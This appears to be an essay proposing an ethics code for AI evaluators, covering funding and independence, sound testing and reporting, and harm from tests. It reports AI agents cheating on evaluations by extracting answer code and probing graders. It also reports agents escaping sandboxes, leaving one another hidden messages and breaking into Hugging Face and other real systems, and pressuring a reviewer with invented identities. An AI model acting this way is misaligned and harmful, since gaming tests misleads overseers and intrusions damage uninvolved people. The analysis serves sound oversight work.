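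The model treats all revenue as profit. If only a fifth of the $1 million were surplus, shading would be worth $80,000. But the model also ignores every renewal after the first. If the same chances applied each time, an evaluator that always reported favourably could expect 0.9/0.1 = 9 further engagements, and one that was always critical could expect 0.5/0.5 = 1, a difference of $8 million in revenue. The model also treats the evaluator as one decision-maker, when the person who writes the report may care more about a job at the developer than about the organisation's contracts. Assignment does not remove that incentive, so a code also needs the employment clause.

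### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on who should pick and pay auditors comes from an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state requires its more polluting plants to have regular environmental audits, and the plants used to choose and pay their own auditors. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the state regulator to test an alternative over two years. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to the new system and left the others in the old one.

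The new system changed several things at once. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technical staff later repeated the auditors' measurements at some of the plants. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how accurate they had been.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Audit firms that worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so the difference was not simply due to more honest auditors. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution, by about 0.21 standard deviations on average.

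In terms of the model, random assignment stopped a report from affecting future work, and the repeated measurements raised the chance of exposure. The accuracy bonus added a financial reason to report truthfully. The Forum's letter does not forbid such a bonus, provided that it is the same whichever way the finding goes. But because the changes were introduced together, the experiment cannot show how much each contributed, and it gives no basis for expecting the same result from the central pool alone.

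The finding that auditors respond to whoever chooses and pays them probably applies to AI evaluators, since it doesn't depend on anything specific to pollution. But the size of the effect can't be assumed to be the same, because the old system in Gujarat was largely corrupt and nobody has produced comparable evidence of false reporting by AI evaluators. Gujarat also had many auditors who could do roughly the same job. A fund that assigned AI evaluators at random might send a specialist in deception to test a model's knowledge of virology, so it would have to draw from a short list for each subject, and some lists might contain only one name.

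AI evaluations are also harder to check than chimney emissions. A second team can measure the same chimney and compare the result with a legal limit, but many AI evaluations have no agreed pass mark, and a developer may change the model before anyone repeats the test. Partial checking is feasible if the developer keeps the tested model available for some months and a second evaluator reruns a random sample of the tests. The plants in Gujarat also faced a regulator that could punish them for a bad report. Without such a regulator, more accurate AI evaluations may not lead to safer models.

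### Bond ratings and company audits

Credit rating agencies once sold their ratings to investors. In 1970 Moody's began to charge bond issuers instead, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares how the two agencies rated the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average. After Standard & Poor's began to do so too, the difference disappeared, mainly because Standard & Poor's raised its ratings for the bonds where it had most to gain. Charging issuers can lead to higher ratings even if no company pays for a particular grade.

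After the financial crisis of 2008, in which many highly rated mortgage securities failed, the US Senate voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to certain securities. The final law required the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea, and the Commission did not adopt it. Assignment seems to be politically difficult even after a disaster, because the companies that choose their raters want to keep doing so.

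Company audits are regulated differently. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other services to it. Enron collapsed the next year. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 left companies paying for their own audits but restricted their relationship with the auditor. It prohibits many of the other services that auditors used to sell to the companies they audit. A committee of independent directors, not the managers, hires the auditor. The lead partner must rotate off after five years, and a firm can't audit a company whose top finance officer worked for the firm on that company's audit within the past year. A new body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), inspects the auditors.

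Several of these rules would work well as clauses for AI evaluators. The limit on other services matches the demand in the Forum's letter that embedded evaluators have no other significant business with the developer. Accenture would have trouble meeting that demand because of its arrangement with Anthropic. The one-year rule covers the movement of staff, which AEF-1's employment question does not. Rotation is less promising because there may be no other evaluator to take over. Having independent directors hire the evaluator would help only if the developer's board is willing to hear bad news.

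Inspecting evaluators requires an institution, and *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024) proposes one for the European Union, modeled on the PCAOB. It would set standards for evaluators' conduct, approve and periodically review evaluators, and check their methods and results. Such an inspector could read an evaluator's records of what it asked the AI model and what it left out. In the model above, this would raise the chance of exposure without relying on readers to become suspicious. A state can also write conditions for evaluators directly into law, as California's independence rules do.

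### Who should pay

Fees from developers are the most obvious source of money. They grow with the number of models that need testing, and they put the cost on the companies that create the risk. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that developers already fund some of the third-party organisations that help to evaluate them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a process in which developers also decide when to engage assessors and how deep the assessments go, based on what they expect to be most informative. Developers often know when a test would be useful, but a company that pays the assessor and also chooses the assessor, the date and the depth has all the control that the Gujarat experiment took away from the plants.

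The international code of ethics for accountants limits this kind of dependence. If one listed client supplies more than 15% of a firm's fees for two years running, the firm must take extra precautions. Few AI evaluators could fund themselves from fees and keep every client below 15%. Even one that earned equal amounts from six frontier developers would get almost 17% of its income from each.

An evaluator can also refuse fees. METR lists its 2026 investigation of an OpenAI incident among the work for which it accepts no compensation. This removed the most direct reason to be lenient with OpenAI. But METR still depends on the companies for access, so $W$ in the model becomes the value of access instead of a fee. Adan and colleagues similarly classify a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control while it runs, but credits from a provider as only partly under its control, because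 the provider can withdraw them.

An evaluator that doesn't take fees from developers needs another source of money. Barnes explains in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR has to compete with developers on pay, because it needs people who follow frontier safety research closely and might otherwise work for them. Donors therefore have to match salaries in one of the richest industries in the world. FAR.AI, another research nonprofit, also relies on donations for its independence, according to its page *We are committed to transparency*. Donations have an advantage over fees because donors rarely mind if a report annoys a developer. But there are few donors, some may hold shares in AI companies, and an evaluator may be as reluctant to disappoint its main donor as a contractor is to disappoint a client.

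A government can pay evaluators out of taxes and, if the law allows, require developers to admit them. It is probably the best funder for tests that involve classified information. But governments also have interests, such as the success of domestic companies, and a new administration can cut the budget. Public funding also does not guarantee institutes an equal say. Adan and colleagues examined three joint tests by the international network of government institutes and found that the institutes leading each test also ran the models. Kenya's institute progressed from annotating data to designing tasks, but there is no record of it running a model. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* proposes choosing case by case among government agencies, agencies working with contractors, grant-funded third parties, and the AI companies themselves.

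A pooled fund would collect money from all the developers and pay evaluators that somebody else assigns. It has the best experimental support of the four options, but only if the evaluators are assigned this way. Germany's TÜV inspection bodies, which Tech Policy Press recommends as a model for AI, grew out of associations that owners of steam boilers paid to inspect their members' boilers. A voluntary fund for AI would be fragile. With five or six large contributors, one that disliked a report could leave and take a large part of the budget with it, so the members would have a reason to keep one another happy. A compulsory levy would solve that problem, but only a legislature could impose one. Until a levy exists, evaluators could write a clause requiring each of them to publish the share of its income and computing power that comes from each developer and donor.

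## Clauses on sound testing and truthful reporting

An evaluator with nothing to gain from the result can still run a poor test or describe a good one badly. Either mistake misleads readers, and rules about fees and shares do not prevent it. The value of accurate public knowledge therefore also supports duties for evaluators to be competent, try hard enough to find out what a model can do, say how uncertain the result is, disclose limits on their access, and correct their errors.

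### The failure behind each duty

The duty of competence guards against tests that measure the wrong thing without the evaluator noticing. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) lists several ways this happens. A missing file can make a task impossible, so the model looks weaker than it is. A refusal can look like ignorance. If the answers were in the training data, the model looks stronger than it is. Evaluators can't see any of these problems in the final score, so the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells them to read transcripts, particularly those of failed or odd runs.

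A code could require evaluators to accept only work they can check in this way, or to bring in someone who can. But this would turn some people away from a field of only a few dozen organisations. Applying the duty to the team as a whole would help, because a virologist and a software tester can fill each other's gaps.

Elicitation means drawing out what a model can do, for example with better prompts, more tools or more computing time. An evaluator who barely tries and then reports that a model can't do something gives false reassurance. In a British government test of hacking ability that OpenAI cites, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI calls avoidable under-elicitation a "measurement failure" and wants evaluators to describe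 a result as a lower bound if performance is still improving when they stop.

Evaluators cannot try every way of eliciting a behavior, so a workable clause would match the effort required to the claim being made. Reporting that a model completed a task takes little elicitation, because the success is sufficient evidence, but an evaluator who reports that a model would not help a skilled attacker has to try roughly as hard as that attacker would.

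Too much tuning causes the opposite error. If evaluators keep adjusting their prompts on the same questions they use for the reported score, they will eventually find wording that happens to suit those questions, and the score will be too high. The network's guidance calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests exploring with a handful of questions, tuning on 70–80% of the question set, and keeping the remaining 20–30% for the final result.

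Evaluators also need to elicit good performance from human participants. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities, and notes that poorly motivated experts set an artificially low baseline. A model compared with them may look more dangerous than it is, so a duty of adequate effort also protects developers.

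Evaluators have a duty to state uncertainty so that readers don't mistake chance for a real difference. Canada's AI safety institute gives an example in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on the website of its parent department, ISED. A model that gets 83 of 100 questions right has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%, so a rival that gets 87 may be no better. Overlapping intervals are only a rough guide, though, because a question-by-question comparison of the two models can detect smaller differences.

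Uncertainty matters even more when a test finds nothing. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task with probability $p$ on each independent attempt. The chance that an evaluator sees no success in $n$ attempts is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

If a model has a 1% chance of succeeding on each attempt, an evaluator who makes 50 attempts will see no success about 61% of the time, while one who makes 500 will see at least one success more than 99% of the time. Readers need the number of attempts to work this out, so reporting only that "the model failed" hides it. At the usual 95% confidence level, 50 failures in a row rule out only success rates above about 6%.

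Evaluators have a duty to disclose limits on their access so that readers do not mistake a narrow test for a thorough one. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, argue that poor access leads evaluators to miss dangers that better tools would have revealed, and to overstate others because they lack the time or background information to check. They note that Apollo Research and the British institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They propose three levels of access, from questioning the model and reading its outputs to examining and retraining the model itself.

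Such a label is useful, but readers also need to know how the missing access affected the conclusion. In its published principles for assessing models, SecureBio commits to saying when its access was insufficient and how that probably affected its judgement of risk. It also says whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions.

The duty to correct errors guards against people relying on a finding after the evaluator has learned it is false. SecureBio promises to publish errata if it finds a mistake or changes its opinion. Most guidance focuses on the report as first published, and neither STREAM's 28 criteria nor the five minimum disclosures in the Canadian post cover later corrections. A code should therefore add this duty and set a deadline, because developers replace models within months and a late correction may help nobody. It should also require the evaluator to tell the developer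 and any regulator known to have relied on the finding. Evaluators will be tempted to call their corrections "updates", and a public log of every change would make that harder.

### Three results from one test

In June 2026, METR (2026) reported on its attempt to measure the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it can complete half the time. METR estimates it from software tasks of different lengths.

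Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. By METR's definition, a model cheats when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its trial submissions to learn about the tests used to grade it. METR said the wording of its instructions may have affected how often Sol cheated.

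The estimate depended on what METR did with these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Impression the figure would give alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | A strong model, but nothing new |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | A large advance |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given; beyond the tasks' reliable range | A model that can do weeks of human work |

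Each treatment has a defect. Counting cheating as failure may understate Sol's ability, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success treats finding the answer key as doing the work. Excluding the attempts removed all the data on several informative long tasks, so little was left to limit how high the estimate could go. That probably explains why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. The middle figure is the less certain of the two that have an interval, although it looks like a sensible compromise.

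METR published all three figures and said it considered none of them a robust measurement. A duty of truthful reporting requires at least that much here. If METR had published only the 11.3 hours, the report could have been entirely true and still left readers badly informed. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is roughly level with Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6, so Sol would have seemed unremarkable. Readers would not have known that the estimate rose more than twentyfold under another scoring rule, or that it was low partly because the model had broken the rules, which is itself a finding about safety.

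The duty still allows headline numbers. According to OpenAI, METR's first estimate for an earlier model, GPT-5.4, was about 13 hours, which fell to about 6 when METR removed the successes that came from cheating. A reader could reasonably use the corrected figure with a note on how METR reached it. A clause might therefore say: "An evaluator shall report how far the main result changes under other defensible scoring choices. If the change would alter a reasonable reader's conclusion, the evaluator shall not present one figure alone."

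Evaluators should also fix their usual scoring rule before they see the results, and say so if it stops working. Otherwise an evaluator could choose the 11.3-hour figure afterwards to reassure the public, or the 270-hour figure to alarm it. METR said that its standard method counts cheating as failure, so readers know which figure it would normally have reported.

METR still drew a conclusion about risk from the long-term trend in AI and other test scores that OpenAI had shared. It judged that Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models at software and research tasks and could not fully automate AI research. METR named these sources, as truthful reporting requires when the company under test supplies part of the evidence for an independent assessment. It also disclosed that OpenAI had to approve the post, and warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.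 METR had put the same note on independence at the top of its report on an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

In the report on Sol, METR took some reassurance from the cheating because it was fairly open and OpenAI's monitoring had caught related misbehaviour, which suggests that the company would notice something worse. But METR said it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to hide it. Because less visible cheating could mean either better behaviour or better concealment, readers need what McCaslin and colleagues ask for, a statement of what evidence would have overturned the conclusion. METR says that telling a well-behaved model from a secretive one takes deep access to the developer's internal systems, which ordinary testing before release does not provide.

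The press coverage suggests that frank reporting can reach the public. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) put the problem in its headline. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* led with the cheating and described the performance figures as barely usable. However, three articles are weak evidence, and a cheating AI is an attractive story anyway, while a caveat about sample size might not have made a headline.

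### Ethical duties and technique in existing guidance

Much of this is already in published guidance, none of which is a code of ethics. STREAM is a voluntary reporting standard, mainly for the documents that developers publish with their models. The network's best-practice document is advice to third-party evaluators on automated tests of ability, and it doesn't cover how to interpret the results. The Canadian post offers general principles and recommends openness by default. OpenAI's playbook is advice to the people who test its models. None of these documents sets a penalty for evaluators who ignore it.

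All four documents call for evaluators to explain what a test was for, exactly which model and settings they used, and what might have distorted the result. STREAM covers interpretation in the most detail, including whether the evaluators chose their thresholds before or after running the test, how long the safety team had to consider the results, and whether anyone seriously disagreed about what the results meant.

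Some of these items are ethical duties and others are technique. An item is technique if an evaluator could replace it with another sound method, and say so, without giving any reader grounds for complaint. Reporting a different kind of interval, for example, wrongs nobody, but leaving out a known uncertainty that would change a reader's mind wrongs that reader.

| Matter | Ethical duty | Technique | Covered by |
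|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Say how far off the result could be | 95% intervals; number of runs | McCaslin and colleagues; ISED |
| Elicitation | Don't report an inability without a serious attempt to find the ability | Choice of tools, prompts and budget | OpenAI; International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science |
| Tuning | Don't present practised questions as fresh ones | A split of 70–80% and 20–30% | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science |
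| Thresholds | Say whether they came before or after the results | The cut-off score; where to register it | McCaslin and colleagues |
| Disagreement | Report disputes that could change the conclusion | Format and length | McCaslin and colleagues |
| Records | Keep enough for somebody else to check the work | Version numbers; labels on logs | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science |

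A code should state the ethical duties and refer to current guidance for the technique. If it prescribed the technique, it would soon be out of date and might oblige evaluators to use a method they knew to be inferior. But if it ignored technique, a disciplinary committee would have little to judge conduct against. Evaluators could be allowed to depart from the guidance as long as they explain why. UK AISI lists how flexible report templates should be as an open question, and the Canadian post warns that rigid rules encourage gaming.

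A code needs separate clauses for sound testing and truthful reporting because neither can make up for the lack of the other. McCaslin and colleagues say that a report can meet their standard even if the tests it describes are badly flawed, provided readers can see the flaws. According to *Audit Cards* (2025), even rigorous tests can offer little insight if evaluators report them selectively.

Evaluators should be a little wary of testing methods that come from the company under test. OpenAI asks those who test its models' abilities to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding tool, and advises them on getting the best performance. This probably improves the tests, and it works against OpenAI's immediate interest in having its models look harmless. But evaluators who relied entirely on that advice could not tell whether it was complete, so they should also try some methods of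 their own and report which methods came from the company.

### When an AI system does the grading

In automated evaluations, a language model often grades the tested model's answers. This is cheap and fast, but the graders make mistakes, some of them systematic. McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which graders recognised answers from models of their own family and scored them more favourably. An evaluator might also use an AI system to search transcripts for cheating. In a case like Sol's, any cheating the search missed would count as success and raise the time horizon.

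A code should make a named person responsible for the grades, whichever system produced them. The evaluator chose the grader, wrote its instructions and decided to publish the result, so the evaluator can prevent or find many of the errors. The company that made the grading model usually knows nothing about the test, and a disciplinary committee can't hold the model itself accountable. If nobody is named, the people who wrote the questions, ran the software and drafted the report can each assume that somebody else checked the grades.

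The clause might read: "For each published finding, the evaluator shall name a person responsible for all the grades, including those an AI system assigned. The report shall state how many automated grades people checked, how they chose which ones to check, and how often they disagreed with the automated grade."

The main drawback of checking automated grades is the time it takes. To show what good reporting looks like, McCaslin and colleagues invent a case in which three experts check 192 of 1,920 automated grades. In another of their invented examples, graders spend an average of eight minutes on each question. At that rate, each of the three experts would need about 26 hours for the sample, or just over three working days. Grading all 1,920 answers by hand would take each of them 32 working days. Automation saves time, but the check could use up most of a very short evaluation such as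 SecureBio's four days with Astra.

A random sample may also miss the errors that matter most. Suppose 10 of 1,000 answers give dangerous help, and the grader misses five of them and makes no other mistakes. It agrees with the experts on 99.5% of the answers but finds only half of the dangerous ones. A random sample of 100 answers would include none of the five misses about 59% of the time. The responsible person should therefore also check answers where an error would change the conclusion, such as those that the grader marked as barely safe or that two graders scored differently.

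The person responsible might also be unfairly blamed for an error that no reasonable check would have found, or face personal abuse after an unpopular finding. The clause should hold people responsible for how well they check, not for getting every grade right. The organisation could also give the person's name to its professional body instead of printing it, but readers would then have to trust that body to act on complaints.

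### Competence in a young science

A duty of competence seems to require agreement on what competent work is, and evaluators don't yet have much. McCaslin and colleagues call the evaluation of dangerous capabilities an "emerging discipline". According to the network's guidance, a model may recognise a test without showing any sign of it, and measuring this is still a research problem. A committee that judged competence might therefore enforce the habits of the best-known organisations and punish people who try something better.

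The objection is strong against a broad clause that requires evaluators to use the right method, but weak against a duty to state what they don't know, because evaluators can report that a method is unsettled without having a settled one. METR could not say how capable Sol was, but it could explain why its estimates differed and which conclusion it still thought safe to draw.

Apollo Research's test of GPT-5.5 shows how specific such a statement can be. To test whether the model would deliberately underperform, Apollo led it to believe that high scores might block its release. GPT-5.5 still answered almost everything correctly, but Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in its reasoning that it suspected a test of its alignment in 52% of the samples, compared with none in the comparison condition. OpenAI, which describes the test in its playbook, says that this finding complicates the result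 but gives readers more information.

The duty to state what is unknown has limits. An evaluator has to be fairly competent to notice what is missing, and a careless one will sincerely report few doubts. Evaluators can also satisfy the duty with a standard paragraph saying that the science is immature, which is true of every report and doesn't help readers judge a particular one. A clause should ask evaluators to name each important unknown and say which way it could push the result and what further work would reduce it.

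Some parts of the work are settled enough for an ordinary duty of competence. Evaluators already know that they should not tune on the questions they report results for, and that they should read some of the transcripts and check an automated grader before relying on it. A professional body could keep a short list of such errors and revise it every year. An evaluator who made one of them without explanation would breach the duty, but trying a new method that turned out badly would not be a breach if the evaluator had described its risks honestly.

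## Clauses on harm caused by tests and findings

A test can be well designed, honestly reported and free of conflicts of interest, and still hurt someone not involved in it. In the summer of 2026, this happened at OpenAI, Anthropic and the British government's testing institute. All three were measuring how well AI agents could hack, and in each case some agents targeted real people or organisations outside the test.

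### Duties to people outside the test

Unlike a company that hires a security firm to break into its network, the owner of an unrelated website has not agreed to be attacked and usually doesn't know a test is taking place, so can't prepare for it. Whoever runs the test or controls the environment it runs in, including a developer's own evaluators, therefore has the duty to prevent harm.

Containment means keeping a test away from every system whose owner hasn't agreed to take part. Prior authorisation requires a named person to decide before the test starts whether the containment is good enough. Without it, the people who want the results are likely to reuse whatever set-up worked last time. Monitoring is necessary because even approved containment sometimes fails. Prompt notice lets the victims change their passwords and find out what the agents took. Repair means cleaning up the damage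 or paying for it. Evaluators owe notice and repair even if they took every reasonable precaution, because they chose to run a risk that the victims had not agreed to.

As of July 2026, no adopted code appears to contain all these clauses. Applying them to the incidents therefore tests the clauses but can't show that anyone committed professional misconduct.

### The breach of Hugging Face

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was running a hacking test called ExploitGym on an unreleased research model and on GPT-5.6 Sol, with some of the usual safeguards off. The agents were supposed to work separately and offline, but they got onto the internet through an internal service for downloading software, which they also used to leave one another messages. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share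 models and datasets, while looking for answers to the test.

The first escape may have been excusable, because OpenAI did try to contain the agents and they got out through previously unknown flaws, but the decisions that followed are harder to excuse. In late May, one of the company's teams had seen an agent get forbidden internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report, an alert on 27 June led staff to the agents' improvised message board, and the staff on call advised that the run did not have to stop. After the software service failed on 4 July, the company made repairs and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

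Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts, with hindsight, that it should have responded earlier to some of them. An authorisation clause would have applied to whoever approved the restart. They seem to have had incomplete information, since the leaders who handled the July failure did not know about the message board. A clause should require the person who approves a restart to see every earlier alert about the same test. OpenAI has since set clearer rules on who can stop or restart a run. After the most severe alerts, staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

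OpenAI did not meet the monitoring duty. It already had software that searches a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not use it on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July, the day it connected its agents to the break-in. By then, Hugging Face had already discovered the intrusion, disclosed it on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's notice was prompt if the deadline runs from the evaluator's discovery, but that rule gives more time to an evaluator that monitors badly. A fairer deadline would run from when a reasonably careful evaluator would have known. The clause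 should also cover people whose systems the agents only passed through. OpenAI's agents used an account at an unnamed company to store stolen material, and took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud platform.

### Anthropic's three break-ins

OpenAI's public disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to review its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of the 141,006 runs reviewed, Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April. In the most serious case, a model took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems.

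Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment. The containment duty applied to both companies, and neither met it. Anthropic says that either could have caught the problem by checking the connections beforehand or reading the logs more thoroughly. A clause that binds "the evaluator" would let each company assume that the other had checked. It would be better to require a named person at each company to test the connection before the first run. Anthropic says it is approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which is a good rule for shared work because victims don't have to wait while two companies decide who is to blame.

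The case also shows why someone should authorise a whole series of runs at once. A person who approves runs one at a time would never see a risk worth refusing, because only six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, led to a break-in. The risk adds up over a series, as it does when a model makes repeated attempts at a dangerous task. At Anthropic's rate, a series of 10,000 independent runs would have about a 35% chance of at least one break-in. This is only a rough guide, because real runs are not independent, and four of the six hit the same organisation.

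Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on Thursday 23 July, the day the review began. It identified the three incidents the next day and notified the victims on Monday. Three days is not unusual, since European data protection law gives companies 72 hours to report a personal data breach to a regulator. But somebody could misuse stolen credentials over a weekend, so a code could reasonably require a short first warning within 24 hours. By 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of the organisations and was helping them recover. Its post does not mention compensation.

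Neither of those two organisations had noticed the break-in, and they might never have learned of it if Anthropic had waited for complaints. A duty to notify victims therefore achieves little unless evaluators also have a duty to look for them. When one evaluator reports a containment failure, others who run similar tests should search their own records for the same kind of failure.

### The British institute's 122 runs

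The AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under the conditions a human attacker would have. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models on two simulated networks. In 10 of them, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to a public software project and invented online identities to pressure its reviewer. The reviewer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm.

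AISI ran the agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that protected the institute's other systems but not outsiders, so it did not meet the containment duty to the public. AISI says that open internet access had been an acceptable risk with earlier models, and that it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough. The delay looks worse because the agents acted between 25 and 28 July, after OpenAI had announced the Hugging Face breach. An authorisation clause would have required whoever was responsible for internet access at AISI to decide again after that announcement. Anthropic had stopped its own hacking tests by then but did not publish the reason until 30 July. A duty to warn other evaluators quickly might have prevented some of the 19 actions.

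Staff stopped every run within an hour of the first alert on 28 July, but the activity had begun three days earlier. The alert came from the institute's general security monitoring, because nobody had built a system to watch the test itself. AISI told GitHub, where much of the activity took place, and worked with it to notify users and remove what the agent had left behind. The summary doesn't date these notices, so it is hard to judge how prompt they were.

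Evaluators can also reduce the risk when they write the tasks. At OpenAI, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Some of AISI's instructions wrongly led agents to conclude that no permitted solution existed. A containment clause could require evaluators to check that each task is solvable, or to let an agent stop and report that it is not. Such a clause would not be enough by itself, because some of AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed.

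### Engineering failures and misbehaving models

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, told Fortune that the rogue agents came from leaky sandboxes (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). On this view, better engineering would have prevented the incidents.

He is largely right about Anthropic's case. The connection was open by mistake, the models used basic techniques, and Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. He is less right about AISI's case, because its sandbox did not leak. OpenAI's sandbox did, but OpenAI also blames habits its model picked up in training, such as cheating to get a higher score. When OpenAI later ran ExploitGym with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell, in some cases by a factor of 100 or more. So containment wasn't the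 only thing that affected what the agents did.

If LeCun is right, the case for these duties is stronger, because somebody was responsible for the engineering. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, argues in The Indian Express' *Godfather of AI calls OpenAI-linked AI agent data breach ‘deeply concerning’* that it is a category error to blame an agent for recklessness instead of the organisation that built it and failed to contain it. A code should likewise put the duty on people and organisations. An evaluator could hardly use the model's misbehaviour as an excuse, because the possibility of misbehaviour was a reason for testing it.

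### The scientists' letter

*An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community*, published in October 2026, calls for both better-behaved models and stronger containment, but it is not binding. Infocom, a Greek technology news site, counted 499 signatories, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

The signatories want organisations that develop, deploy or test models capable of hacking to start by "airgapping" them (disconnecting them from the internet). This would have prevented the break-ins in Anthropic's tests and the actions in AISI's. It would probably have prevented the Hugging Face breach too, because OpenAI's supposedly offline agents escaped through an online service. But an agent without the internet can't fetch tools or look things up, so the test may understate what a real attacker could do with it. The letter treats airgapping as an initial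 default, and calls for an international body to set standards for safely giving models more access. Until those standards exist, a code could say: "An evaluator shall run hacking tests offline. If a test needs a connection, a named person shall approve in writing each outside system that it may reach."

The same body would keep a register of containment failures. Organisations would have to report them, and the reports would eventually become public. The OECD already runs a public incident monitor. Its entry on the Anthropic case, OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), has a summary written by an AI system and appeared after Anthropic had published its own account. A compulsory register could also collect failures that nobody has announced. There are probably some, since Infocom reports that a Meta model committed a similar breach and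 that a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI bypassed a sandbox's restrictions and copied test answers from GitHub.

A register might have helped in 2026. OpenAI's agents first got unintended internet access through the software service on 26 May, and a report at that point could have led Anthropic to search its records two months earlier. But OpenAI's leaders did not grasp the significance of what one of its teams had seen, so the company might not have filed one. The duty to report should therefore cover any unintended connection between a test and the outside world, even if it seemed unimportant or did no damage.

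Companies can also disclose failures voluntarily, as OpenAI did in September when it revealed six more cases of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour and announced a new system for such disclosures, according to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*. In Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), the computer scientist James Mickens commends OpenAI and Anthropic for publishing reports but says the public can't fully verify them. He understands why a company would not want to describe its sandbox in detail, but thinks that more people looking would find more problems. A register could give investigators the full details and the public a summary. The letter should replace "eventually" with a deadline, however, because the summary may otherwise appear after the models concerned have been replaced.

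### When to withhold a finding

Harm can also come from what people learn from a test. ISED calls for openness by default, with three exceptions: datasets with dangerous content, methods for getting past a model's safeguards, and test questions that could end up in training data. It distinguishes the public from trusted bodies such as government institutes, and from developers, who may need full details to fix a problem. The public could get a description of how the evaluator built and checked a dangerous dataset, perhaps with invented examples, instead of the dataset itself.

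ExploitGym shows how a published test can contribute to harm. Once online, some of OpenAI's agents read the paper and code that describe the test. According to OpenAI, most agents already had the right answers, which are easy to reconstruct from the code. But the published version also checks how a model found its answer, so many kept attacking Hugging Face for days to try to pass that check, which OpenAI's own version did not include. The people who published ExploitGym could hardly have foreseen this, and other researchers need the code to use the test, but published code should not give away the answers.

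Safety research can also advance the dangerous abilities it studies. Developers can use a released test set to generate new training data, so a good test of hacking skill may help train models to hack. Safeguards can have a similar effect. OpenAI is now training its agents to stop at impossible tasks and to stay within their permissions on long ones. That should make the agents safer, but it would also make them more useful for unsupervised work and give companies a reason to deploy them more widely. A clause that forbade all such research would end much of the field. A code could instead require researchers to write down, before they start, which dangerous ability the work might advance and whether they could answer the same question with a smaller demonstration.

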